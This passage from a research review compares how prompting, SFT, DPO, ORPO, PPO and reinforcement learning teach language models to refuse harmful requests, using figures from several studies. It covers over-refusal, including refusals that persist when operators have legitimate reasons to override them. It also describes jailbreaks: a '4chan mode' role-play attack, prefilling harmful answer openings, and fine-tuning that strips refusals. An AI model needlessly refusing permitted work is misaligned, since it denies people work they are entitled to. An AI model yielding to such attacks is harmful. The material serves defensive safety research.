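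2. **Set a target before training.** The target should reflect what each kind of error costs. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful and the test rates hold in use. Compared with its DPO version, the SFT version of Qwen 7B would refuse about three more harmful requests and 485 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if missing one harmful request is worse than about 167 needless refusals.

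3. **Sweep the mixture.** Vary the number of refusals and the number of look-alikes separately, and judge the results on a validation set that is not the final test. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combines 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 look-alikes, and settles on 1,200 of each. The sweep should include small amounts. *DataRx* (2026) finds that a few examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced attack success, while larger shares sometimes increased it again. Checkpoints from different points in training belong in the sweep as well, because ALLaM went from 39.9/98.2 to 19.5/92.4 between steps 50 and 200 on a single mixture.

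4. **Repeat the best candidates with new seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of H for the selected Arabic mixtures was between 0.4 and 1.1 points. Fanar averaged 89.95% and missed the 90% target in one run out of three. An operator who really needs 90% should therefore look for a mixture that scores a couple of points higher in the sweep, and then test it again with a second judge and in every language or dialect that its users write.

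## Experiments that compare the methods side by side

To compare the methods fairly, researchers would train copies of one model in different ways on equivalent data, then measure both H and B on requests that were in none of the training data. Equivalence is hard to define, however. A demonstration contains one answer to a request and a preference pair contains two, so if SFT and DPO use the same requests, DPO trains on twice as many answers, half of them examples of what to avoid. In RLHF, the reward model may also have been trained on thousands of comparisons for requests that are missing from the other methods' data. Researchers have handled this in different ways, which is partly why their rankings of the methods disagree.

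### Imitation and comparison on the same pairs

In the cleanest of these experiments, which didn't involve refusals, Askell and colleagues trained models on pairs of good and bad answers in two ways. Imitation models learned to reproduce the good answer, as in SFT, while preference models learned to score it above the bad one, as a reward model does. Both were then tested on picking the better answer from new candidates. An imitation model's pick was the answer whose tokens were, on average, most probable under the model.

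Preference models did far better than imitation models on the three tasks where one answer was better than another only by degree, and their lead often grew with model size. In these tasks, the models had to choose the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a description, or the more pleasant of two situations. The two kinds of model did about equally well on the other six tasks, which had right and wrong answers. These included judging whether an action is morally acceptable and whether a piece of code passes its tests.

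Training on demonstrations is at a disadvantage when answers range from poor to good instead of being simply right or wrong. The developer either keeps only the best answers, which leaves little data, or trains the model to copy mediocre ones. Preference training can make use of mediocre answers, because a comparison between two of them still shows which is better.

Refusal has elements of both. Whether to write the phishing email is close to a yes-or-no question, while answers to the paracetamol question differ by degree. An answer that gives the limit and the warning is better than one that gives only the limit, and both are better than a refusal. On this evidence, demonstrations should teach a model to refuse plainly harmful requests about as well as preference pairs do, but preference pairs should help more with careful answers. Askell and colleagues warn that the distinction can be unclear,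 because code that passes its tests can still be well or badly written.

That is a prediction from other tasks, and it concerns ranking answers, which is easier than writing them. The Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with DPO ranked refusals first in nearly all its training pairs but never refused in the test. The tie on code may also make imitation look more effective than it is, because the models had already been trained on a lot of Python before the experiment.

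### Crowdworkers against prompted and RLHF models

A year later, Anthropic tested some of the methods on people who were trying to cause trouble. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get bad behaviour out of four kinds of assistant:

- a plain base model with one sample conversation in its prompt, which kept it to the format
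- a base model prompted with the 14 polite conversations from 2021
- a best-of-16 system, in which the prompted model wrote 16 answers and a preference model picked the least harmful
- an RLHF model, trained from the prompted model to score highly with the same preference model

Each type of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The team assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which one they had. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the preference model scored the worst answer in each conversation.

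Models prompted with the 14 conversations were not discernibly harder to break than plain models, although the same prompt had made large models less toxic when completing a fixed list of text openings. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that fixed openings are less adversarial than a person who can try again. The best-of-16 system was the hardest to break, but the team thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Nobody measured how it handled harmless requests.

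RLHF models became harder to break as they grew, and at the largest size they matched the best-of-16 system, but only on the preference model's scores, which RLHF had trained the models to raise. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, though those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, kappa among all four raters was only 0.32 on the five-point scale, or 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. The improvement with size is therefore plausible but less certain than the main chart suggests.

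The crowdworkers also missed some attacks. Anthropic staff found that they could get the RLHF model to produce offensive text by asking it to play a malevolent character, for example by telling it to enter "4chan mode". The published attacks don't include this type.

The experiment is often useful as evidence for RLHF over prompting, but the two methods used very different amounts of data. The prompt contained 14 conversations and no refusals, while the preference model learned from comparisons collected during 17,739 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. A modern system prompt gives explicit instructions to a model that has learned to follow them, and in the Harvard experiment such prompts brought an assistant model close to a safety-trained one. Ganguli and colleagues also didn't test a model trained on refusal demonstrations, so their results can't show whether SFT on a few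 thousand good refusals would have worked as well as RLHF.

### Several preference methods on one set of pairs

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared the preference methods with each other. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on everyday instructions. They then trained copies of this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of ordinary pairs and about 10,800 safety pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. They also used PPO's reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

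The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The familiar requests come from the same collection as the training pairs, and the other two sets were new to the models. All figures are for ordinary random sampling.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 from the SFT model | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
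| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

With nearly deterministic sampling, DPO's rates on the two new sets were 12.6% and 2.6%, and PPO's were 18.0% and 0.4%. The margins of error on these sets are 1 to 4 points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the large gaps. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of the harmfulness labels they checked.

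The SFT model in the first row had no refusals to learn from, so its result is weak evidence of how well SFT can teach refusal. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of adding the safety pairs. The gap between 91.3% and 2.4% therefore mostly reflects the presence or absence of safety data, rather than an advantage of DPO over SFT.

The rows for PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO are easier to compare because these methods share a starting model and data. But each method has its own settings. The team noticed that needless refusals rose steeply when PPO's KL divergence went above 6, so they adjusted the KL penalty to keep it below that level. The other methods might also have improved with more tuning.

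DPO's refusals were also more constructive than PPO's. On the two new sets, its answers were at least as good as the reference at offering guidance or alternatives in 63% and 75% of cases, compared with 46% and 33% for PPO. A drawback was that DPO also gave long answers to ordinary requests. Its rate of needless refusals never exceeded 2.7%, but the harmless prompts were everyday instructions and posts to summarise, so the test could have missed refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill weeds.

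DPO lost its lead when the team repeated the experiment on Qwen2, this time without a PPO model. With the same kind of sampling, about 42% of the DPO model's answers were harmful on both new sets, compared with 17% and 16% for KTO and 48% and 60% for ORPO. DPO went from clearly better than KTO to clearly worse even though the loss functions were the same, so a ranking from one model is weak evidence of how the methods will rank on another.

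### SFT, reasoned SFT and ORPO

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways, and their SFT data included some refusals. For SFT, they combined 16,000 everyday Alpaca examples with 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails. Reasoned SFT added an explanation, written by GPT-4o, before each answer. ORPO used preference pairs from BeaverTails.

They tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, which ranged from plain questions to role-play and encoded text. They also used the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones.

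| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoned SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoned SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
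| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoned SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO beat plain SFT on all three measures with every model, though the difference in over-refusal on Gemma was within the margin of error. Reasoned SFT was nearly as safe as ORPO on StrongREJECT and refused far fewer harmless look-alikes than plain SFT did. The reasoning helped much less against WildJailbreak's longer and more elaborate disguises. In one example, the Llama model's reasoning classified a disguised request for misinformation as safe, and the model then wrote the misinformation.

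The training data in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison was only partly matched across methods, although they describe it as fixed. They looked up the 4,000 BeaverTails prompts in the original dataset and got 11,179 pairs for ORPO, 2.8 times as many safety examples as SFT had. The paper describes no Alpaca examples in the ORPO data, so safety examples seem to have made up all of ORPO's training data and only a fifth of SFT's. ORPO's lower harm rates could come from training on bad answers, on more safety data, or both. Training SFT on the preferred answers from the same 11,179 pairs would have helped separate these explanations.

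Its lower over-refusal is more surprising, since a model trained mostly on safety data usually refuses more. The way the team counted refusals may partly explain it. They searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals in other words. Reasoned demonstrations may teach a model to decline without those phrases, so the 0.8% for reasoned SFT may be too low. The team also tried Llama Guard 3, the classifier they used for harmful answers, which gave the Gemma SFT model an over-refusal rate of 0%, compared with 36% by phrase matching. But Llama Guard checks whether an answer is harmful, and a needless refusal isn't, so it is unsuitable for measuring over-refusal.

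Some of the safety gains also came with a loss of ability. On 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions, where guessing would score 25%, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after reasoned SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. Gemma also scored higher after SFT (roughly 54%) than after ORPO (roughly 46%). A model that knows less may give fewer usable answers to harmful requests, and a judge could count its useless answers as safe.

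For each version of the models, the team also computed the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, which gives a direction associated with refusing. In all three models, the directions for SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction for reasoned SFT. Learning to explain a refusal therefore seems to change how the model produces it.

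### Prompts, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on one test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Command, Cultivate*, tested all the main methods on the same 420 prompts from WildJailbreak. Half were disguised harmful requests, and half were harmless requests written in the same style. GPT-4 judged the answers.

The warning prompt told the model to think step by step and to refuse any instruction that might cause safety issues. A second prompt contained one harmless and one harmful example with reasoning. SFT used 2,697 requests, split equally among those that called for a refusal, an ordinary answer and a careful answer. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, then the share of harmless requests refused.

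| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% / 8.1% | 61.0% / 9.5% | 23.3% / 21.0% |
| Warning prompt | 56.2% / 10.5% | 38.6% / 19.5% | 15.2% / 46.7% |
| Prompt with two examples | 30.5% / 18.1% | 32.9% / 12.9% | 43.3% / 11.0% |
| Plain SFT | 22.9% / 26.7% | 31.0% / 11.4% | 22.4% / 25.7% |
| Reasoned SFT | 17.2% / 6.2% | 39.1% / 6.7% | 9.5% / 9.5% |
| Reasoned SFT, then DPO | | | 4.8% / 13.4% |
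| Reasoned SFT, then PPO | | | 7.6% / 9.0% |

For Mistral, two examples in a prompt produced most of the improvement on harmful requests that SFT did. The same prompt made Llama less safe, and the warning prompt made it refuse nearly half the harmless requests. Each change to a prompt mainly reduced either unsafe answers or refusals of harmless requests while increasing the other. Reasoned SFT reduced both kinds of error for Mistral and Llama, but Qwen gave more unsafe answers with it than with plain SFT. The training and test prompts came from the same dataset, which probably favoured SFT over prompting.

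Besides the reasoning, plain and reasoned SFT differed in the source and filtering of their answers. The plain answers came with the dataset, while GPT-4o generated the reasoned ones, given a written policy, and the team discarded those that misclassified the request. Better answers could account for some of the improvement.

The table includes DPO and PPO only as extra steps after reasoned SFT, and only for Llama, so it can't show how either would have done in place of reasoned SFT. The differences are also small in absolute terms. Out of 210 harmful requests, the model gave unsafe answers to 20 after SFT, 10 after DPO and 16 after PPO. Out of 210 harmless requests, it refused 20, 28 and 19, respectively. DPO made the model more cautious with both kinds of request, even though the team had balanced its 738 training pairs between them. DPO doesn't always increase over-refusal, since in the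 Arabic study it did so for one model but reduced it for others. PPO looks slightly better balanced, but the team trained its reward model on 4,182 pairs, far more than it used for DPO.

One of the published examples is close to the phishing request. A user asks for a deceptive email aimed at someone with mild memory loss and says it is for a course that teaches elderly people to spot fraud. After SFT, the model reasoned that the purpose was educational and wrote the email, with a slot for the phishing link. After PPO, it reached the opposite conclusion and refused. Its reasoning mentioned both the fraud and the educational purpose each time, but after PPO the fraud outweighed the educational purpose.

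### Reinforcement learning and SFT in reasoning models

Reinforcement learning takes more resources than SFT, so if SFT already works, the extra resources are worth using only if they improve the results. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested whether they do by training three reasoning models with each method on the same prompts, taken from STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety examples. With SFT, the models learned to imitate the answers in the set. With reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers, which a ready-made reward model scored.

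AttaQ uses a different reward model to score answers to adversarial questions from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses. AIME 2024 is a set of difficult maths problems. In each cell, the first figure is for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and the second is for Qwen3 8B.

| Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 46.3% / 74.2% |
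| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.49 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 42.6% / 67.6% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.41 / 0.43 | 39.6% / 60.1% |
| Preference training on R2D-R1 | 0.59 / 0.79 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 41.7% / 68.3% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.51 | 46.9% / 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 49.5% / 75.2% |

Reinforcement learning scored best on every measure in the table, but the choice of SFT dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. For the DeepSeek model, moving from SafeChain to STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39, and replacing SFT with reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts added another 0.02. The two R2D-R1 rows also compare methods on a shared dataset. In those rows, preference training made the models at least as safe as SFT did and preserved more of their mathematical ability.

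A dataset that suits one model may also do little for another. SFT on STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score of the third model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, by only 0.02. STAR-1's reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, and Jia and colleagues found that the distilled DeepSeek model assigned those texts a higher probability before training than Granite did. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from answers in its own style. On Granite, reinforcement learning did better than SFT in most categories of harm.

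The experiment's largest omission is that it didn't measure over-refusal. AIR-Bench rewards refusal and AttaQ contains only adversarial questions, so neither would show whether a model had also begun to refuse harmless requests. Reinforcement learning got higher safety scores without harming mathematical ability, but the experiment doesn't show that it separated harmful requests from harmless ones any better. Reinforcement learning also used a reward model with information from preference data that SFT didn't have.

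### Why ORPO ranks first in one study and last in another

The studies differ in what they include, as the table below shows.

| Study | Prompt | SFT | Preference pairs without RL | RL | Matched data | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | No | Yes, but no refusals | Preference models only | No | Yes | No |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
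| Janiak and colleagues | No | Yes, but no safety data | DPO, ORPO, KTO | Yes | Among preference methods | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | No | Yes | ORPO | No | Partly | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | DPO after SFT | After SFT | Partly | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Yes | One method | Yes | Prompts only | No |

ORPO was the safest method for Nguyen and colleagues and the least safe of the four preference methods for Janiak and colleagues. Much of this conflict arises because the teams compared ORPO with different methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared it only with two kinds of SFT. In Janiak and colleagues' LLaMA-7B experiment, ORPO also beat SFT, by 17 points on BeaverTails and 46 on DataAdvisor, but lost to other preference methods trained on the same pairs. Both results are consistent with DPO or PPO being safest, followed by ORPO and then SFT. However, ORPO had more safety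 data than SFT in both studies, so its lead over SFT may disappear when the two get equal amounts.

The absolute rates are harder to reconcile. After ORPO, LLaMA-7B still gave harmful answers to more than 40% of requests, most of them undisguised, while the three newer models did so for no more than 4% of StrongREJECT requests, many of which were disguised. The number of safety pairs was almost the same, at about 10,800 and 11,200, but Janiak and colleagues mixed theirs with nearly as many everyday examples, which may have weakened the effect on refusals. The newer base models' web training data probably also contained many more assistant-style refusals, giving them a stronger initial tendency to refuse that further training could build on.

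The tests and judges differed too. Janiak's judge compared each answer with a good reference answer. Llama Guard classified each answer on its own, and could have labeled a confused answer harmless. Instructions to human judges can also bias a comparison. In Anthropic's test of Constitutional AI against RLHF, for example, only the people judging the final models were told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones.

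A third study, *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), also favours ORPO, but it measured how much resistance to jailbreaks models lost when they already refused harmful requests and were then trained on ordinary subjects such as maths and law. With large amounts of maths data, SFT and DPO weakened that resistance most and ORPO least. The rejected answers in the DPO and ORPO pairs included unsafe ones, which SFT did not use. This difference can't fully explain ORPO's advantage, because DPO used them too and still did badly.

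ORPO may have preserved the refusals partly because it taught the model less. At the largest budget, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the maths problems, and 8.7% of attacks against it succeeded. With inoculation prompting, which puts explicit requests for bad behaviour into some of the training prompts, the model solved 73.5% of the problems and 9.3% of attacks succeeded. ORPO's advantage was specific to maths. Averaged over all amounts of training on engineering, law or cybersecurity, ORPO, SFT and DPO were within about a point of one another.

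The two teams offer opposite accounts of ORPO's design, which combines an SFT term with a preference term. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the SFT term made ORPO generalise poorly to new requests. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that combining the two terms made it robust. Neither team tested its explanation by varying the weight of the SFT term. The second view has some support from Razin and colleagues, who found that adding an SFT term to DPO stopped refusals from becoming less likely.

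### Other conflicts in the results

Best-of-16 selection was the strongest defence in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 experiments but did little for LLaMA-7B. Selection can only choose among the answers the model writes. If each answer to a DataAdvisor request had an independent 91.3% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful 23% of the time, so a perfect selector would reduce the harmful rate to 23%. The actual rate was 73.9%. Either the 16 answers tended to be alike, or the reward model often failed to pick a safe one. With nearly deterministic sampling, the answers differed less and the rate was 88.1%. Ganguli and colleagues started from a model prompted to be harmless, so their selector probably had more safe or evasive answers to choose from.

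The results for SFT and DPO also conflict. In a small study, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) applied both methods to OPT-350M, a tiny model by current standards, using the same Anthropic dialogues. SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, while DPO used the full preference pairs. The share of harmless answers was 42% before training, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO and 44% after SFT followed by DPO.

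With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. DPO also ran for only one pass through the data and trained only a small set of added weights, while SFT ran for two passes. The test selected "harmful" prompts by searching for the words "kill", "murder" and "rape", which would also have selected the question about weeds.

The multilingual experiment on Aya 23 is a better guide, because SFT and DPO used the same pairs and human annotators read the answers. SFT alone made the model safer than DPO alone did, and adding DPO after SFT improved ordinary answers but not safety. This is what we would expect from the 2021 experiments if the response to a plainly harmful request is mostly either right or wrong, while answer quality varies by degree. That expectation has not been tested directly on requests like the paracetamol question, where refusal and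 answer quality are hardest to separate.

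## How well each method's refusals hold up after release

A model that passes every refusal test at release can still become unsafe later. Instructions in a system prompt stop working when an operator leaves them out. Trained refusals stay in the weights, but companies can weaken them by fine-tuning the model for their own purposes, and attackers keep looking for inputs that the developer didn't foresee. A method with a slightly worse test score might be the better choice if its refusals last longer.

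### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Much of safety training's effect is on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They gave the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made each of its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the share from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore produce a good test score just by making a refusal opening more likely.

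To check whether real safety training had taken this shortcut, the team compared each trained model with its base one token at a time. Let c be a harmful request followed by the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. The difference at position k is then

D_KL( π_trained(next token | c) ‖ π_base(next token | c) ).

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the trained model and the base model was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would.

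Suppose a model starts writing a phishing email only 0.1% of the time but, once it has started, continues 95% of the time. It will pass almost any ordinary test, but it will probably write the email if anything gets it past the opening. Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were.

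The main training methods seem to share this weakness. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model's own answers soon begin with refusals, so the reward model rarely gets a half-written harmful answer to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that, in both SFT and DPO, the later words of a refusal contribute very little to the early training updates because they follow predictably from the first ones. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also describe changes concentrated in early positions after SFT and RLHF.

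Training a model to reason before it answers changes where safety training affects its output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The effect of the safety training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. With the reasoning-based method in *SAVeR²* (2026), divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety prompts, and low on general ones. This is encouraging, but divergence only measures where a model has changed, and a large change could still be easy to undo.

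### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is a set of "safety recovery examples". Each contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text is unnatural, since it breaks off in the middle of the harmful answer, but it teaches the model that it can still stop. The loss is

−0.2 × log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) − 0.8 × log P(original answer | ordinary request),

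averaged over the examples. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal demonstration, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model to keep giving its old answers to everyday Alpaca instructions.

This training used only 256 harmful requests and cut the 42.1% figure to 2.8% and the 57.0% figure to 4.5%. It also lowered the success rates of two other kinds of attack on HEx-PHI, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Most of the advantage of DOOR, the modified DPO method, comes from examples of the same type.

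Training on examples that put unsafe text before a refusal may work only on a model that already refuses. Qi and colleagues had started from Llama 2 Chat, which had been through Meta's whole safety programme. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried such examples in the first safety training of three base models. Llama 3 8B then gave harmful answers to 77.4% of harmful requests, compared with 41.9% after training on plain refusals. Qwen2.5 7B also got worse, while Mistral 7B improved from 23.9% to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the examples can teach a model to produce unsafe text.

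### Later fine-tuning by users

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even when the new data is harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about 25 updates on 100 everyday Alpaca examples. They did the same with versions that had received extra SFT on safety data. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, whose requests are undisguised. The last two columns are for LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights.

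| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Both versions with extra safety training had a perfect score before the new fine-tuning, so that score did not predict how long their refusals would last. The version trained on 256 safety examples ended up less safe than the model as released. LoRA prevented most of the damage from fine-tuning on a small dataset, but much less of the damage from a large one.

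The full fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. But Qwen2.5 7B lost less than five points, and its attack success rate still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, so a general loss of ability can't explain the loss of refusals. Some of the new answers may have been harmless, though. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models generally comply with harmful requests more often than they give harmful answers, and that the two measures agree less in small models.

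The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after the fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after the fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore add a few refusals at the end and test H again. It should also test B, because Guo and colleagues' knowledge tests for side effects wouldn't reveal needless refusals.

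A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also protect the opening tokens during training. Qi and colleagues multiply the usual SFT correction for token t by

w = 2σ( −β d ),

where d is how much the token's log-probability has risen since fine-tuning began. At the start d is 0 and w is 1, so training proceeds as usual. If d reaches 2, w falls to 0.04 with β = 2 but only to 0.90 with β = 0.1. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening of an answer can't move far while the remainder can.

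After ordinary fine-tuning to summarise chats, Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the constraint was applied during fine-tuning, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well, at 50.1 compared with 51.7 without it. After fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data, the rate was 4.6% with the constraint and 88.9% without it. The constraint reduced performance more on maths, where accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it, even though fine-tuning on maths did little harm to safety. Gemma lost almost no safety on the harmless datasets even without the constraint. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also train without the constraint.

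Some trained behaviours last longer. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) finds that some safety decisions persist even when an operator has a legitimate reason to override them, and that fine-tuning with LoRA sometimes makes this worse. Durability is therefore a drawback when the refusal is needless.

### Six training objectives as the amount of training grows

Guo and colleagues used ordinary SFT for the later training. In *Objective Matters* (January 2026), Vennemeyer and colleagues asked whether another objective would do less harm. They took models that already refused and trained them on maths, engineering, law or cybersecurity, using LoRA and between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. They compared SFT, SFT with a KL penalty, DPO, ORPO, inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning, which attaches a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" to each prompt. They then measured how often five kinds of jailbreak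 succeeded.

The training objective made little difference to safety at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. On the maths data, the differences grew from about 200,000 tokens. Jailbreaks succeeded increasingly often against the SFT and DPO models, while their success rate against the ORPO models stopped rising and in some settings fell. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, results depended mostly on the model at 25,000 tokens, but by 400,000 tokens models trained with the same objective had begun to show similar results.

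The averages give much weaker support to this account. Over all budgets and all five kinds of jailbreak, the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B after maths training were 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for SFT, 9.1% for DPO, 9.5% for conditional fine-tuning, 10.1% for inoculation prompting and 11.5% for the KL penalty, with margins of error of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The KL penalty, supposedly one of the safest choices, had the highest rate, while SFT had the second-lowest despite supposedly being one of the riskiest. An average over budgets can hide a late rise, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the clearest separation between objectives came from a single kind of jailbreak, so a developer shouldn't rely on it too heavily.

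Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO's vulnerability stops rising because its preference term keeps pushing safe and unsafe answers apart throughout training, while its SFT term holds the model close to the preferred answers. DPO has no SFT term, so the model's answers can drift as long as the ranking stays correct. Likelihood displacement arises in the same way. Some of ORPO's rejected answers were unsafe, which may also have kept teaching the model to refuse during the maths training, although DPO had these answers too. A version of SFT with some refusals mixed in would have been a fairer comparison.

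The team also tested for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy by counting how often a model picked answers typical of each trait. At 400,000 tokens and above, these scores rose with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting but did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty. The KL model still performed poorly on average against jailbreaks, which suggests that a stable personality score is a poor indicator of stable refusals.

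In these experiments, how the user fine-tunes seems to matter more than the objective. The best and worst objectives for maths were less than five points apart on average. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, switching from LoRA to training all the weights changed the result by 73 points for Llama as released. The tests and training settings differed, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

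### Stock refusals and answers tied to the request

The wording of the original refusals may also affect how long they last. Zhang and colleagues found that about half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that the model learns such a stock phrase as an outlier, an isolated habit with little connection to the rest of its language. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The first correction was eight times as large for the fixed refusal as for a safe answer tailored to the request.

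They therefore trained models on answers that explain what is wrong with each request. For SFT, another model wrote these answers, and the data contained 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones. For DPO, they sampled 50 answers per request from the model itself and preferred those that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. Standard training used fixed refusals for SFT and existing pairs of safe and unsafe answers for DPO. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers before and after further SFT on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. For the SFT models, this further training used 10,000 instructions.

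| Model and safety training | Standard | Tied to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.1% → 75.4% | 0.2% → 71.3% |
| Alpaca 7B, DPO | 66.3% → 86.8% | 58.1% → 84.4% |
| Vicuna 7B, DPO | 7.6% → 48.5% | 3.5% → 45.8% |

The models trained on request-specific answers were safer at the end in all six comparisons, by 16 to 19 points after SFT but only 2 to 4 after DPO. It is less clear that their refusals were more durable. In three of the six comparisons, their share of harmful answers rose by more points than it did with standard training, so their advantage at the end came from a safer start. The best evidence for durability comes from Llama 3, whose share of harmful answers rose by 26 points instead of 38. Training on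 request-specific answers didn't make that model noticeably more cautious. It refused 9.6% of the harmless XSTest requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 9.2% after training on fixed refusals.

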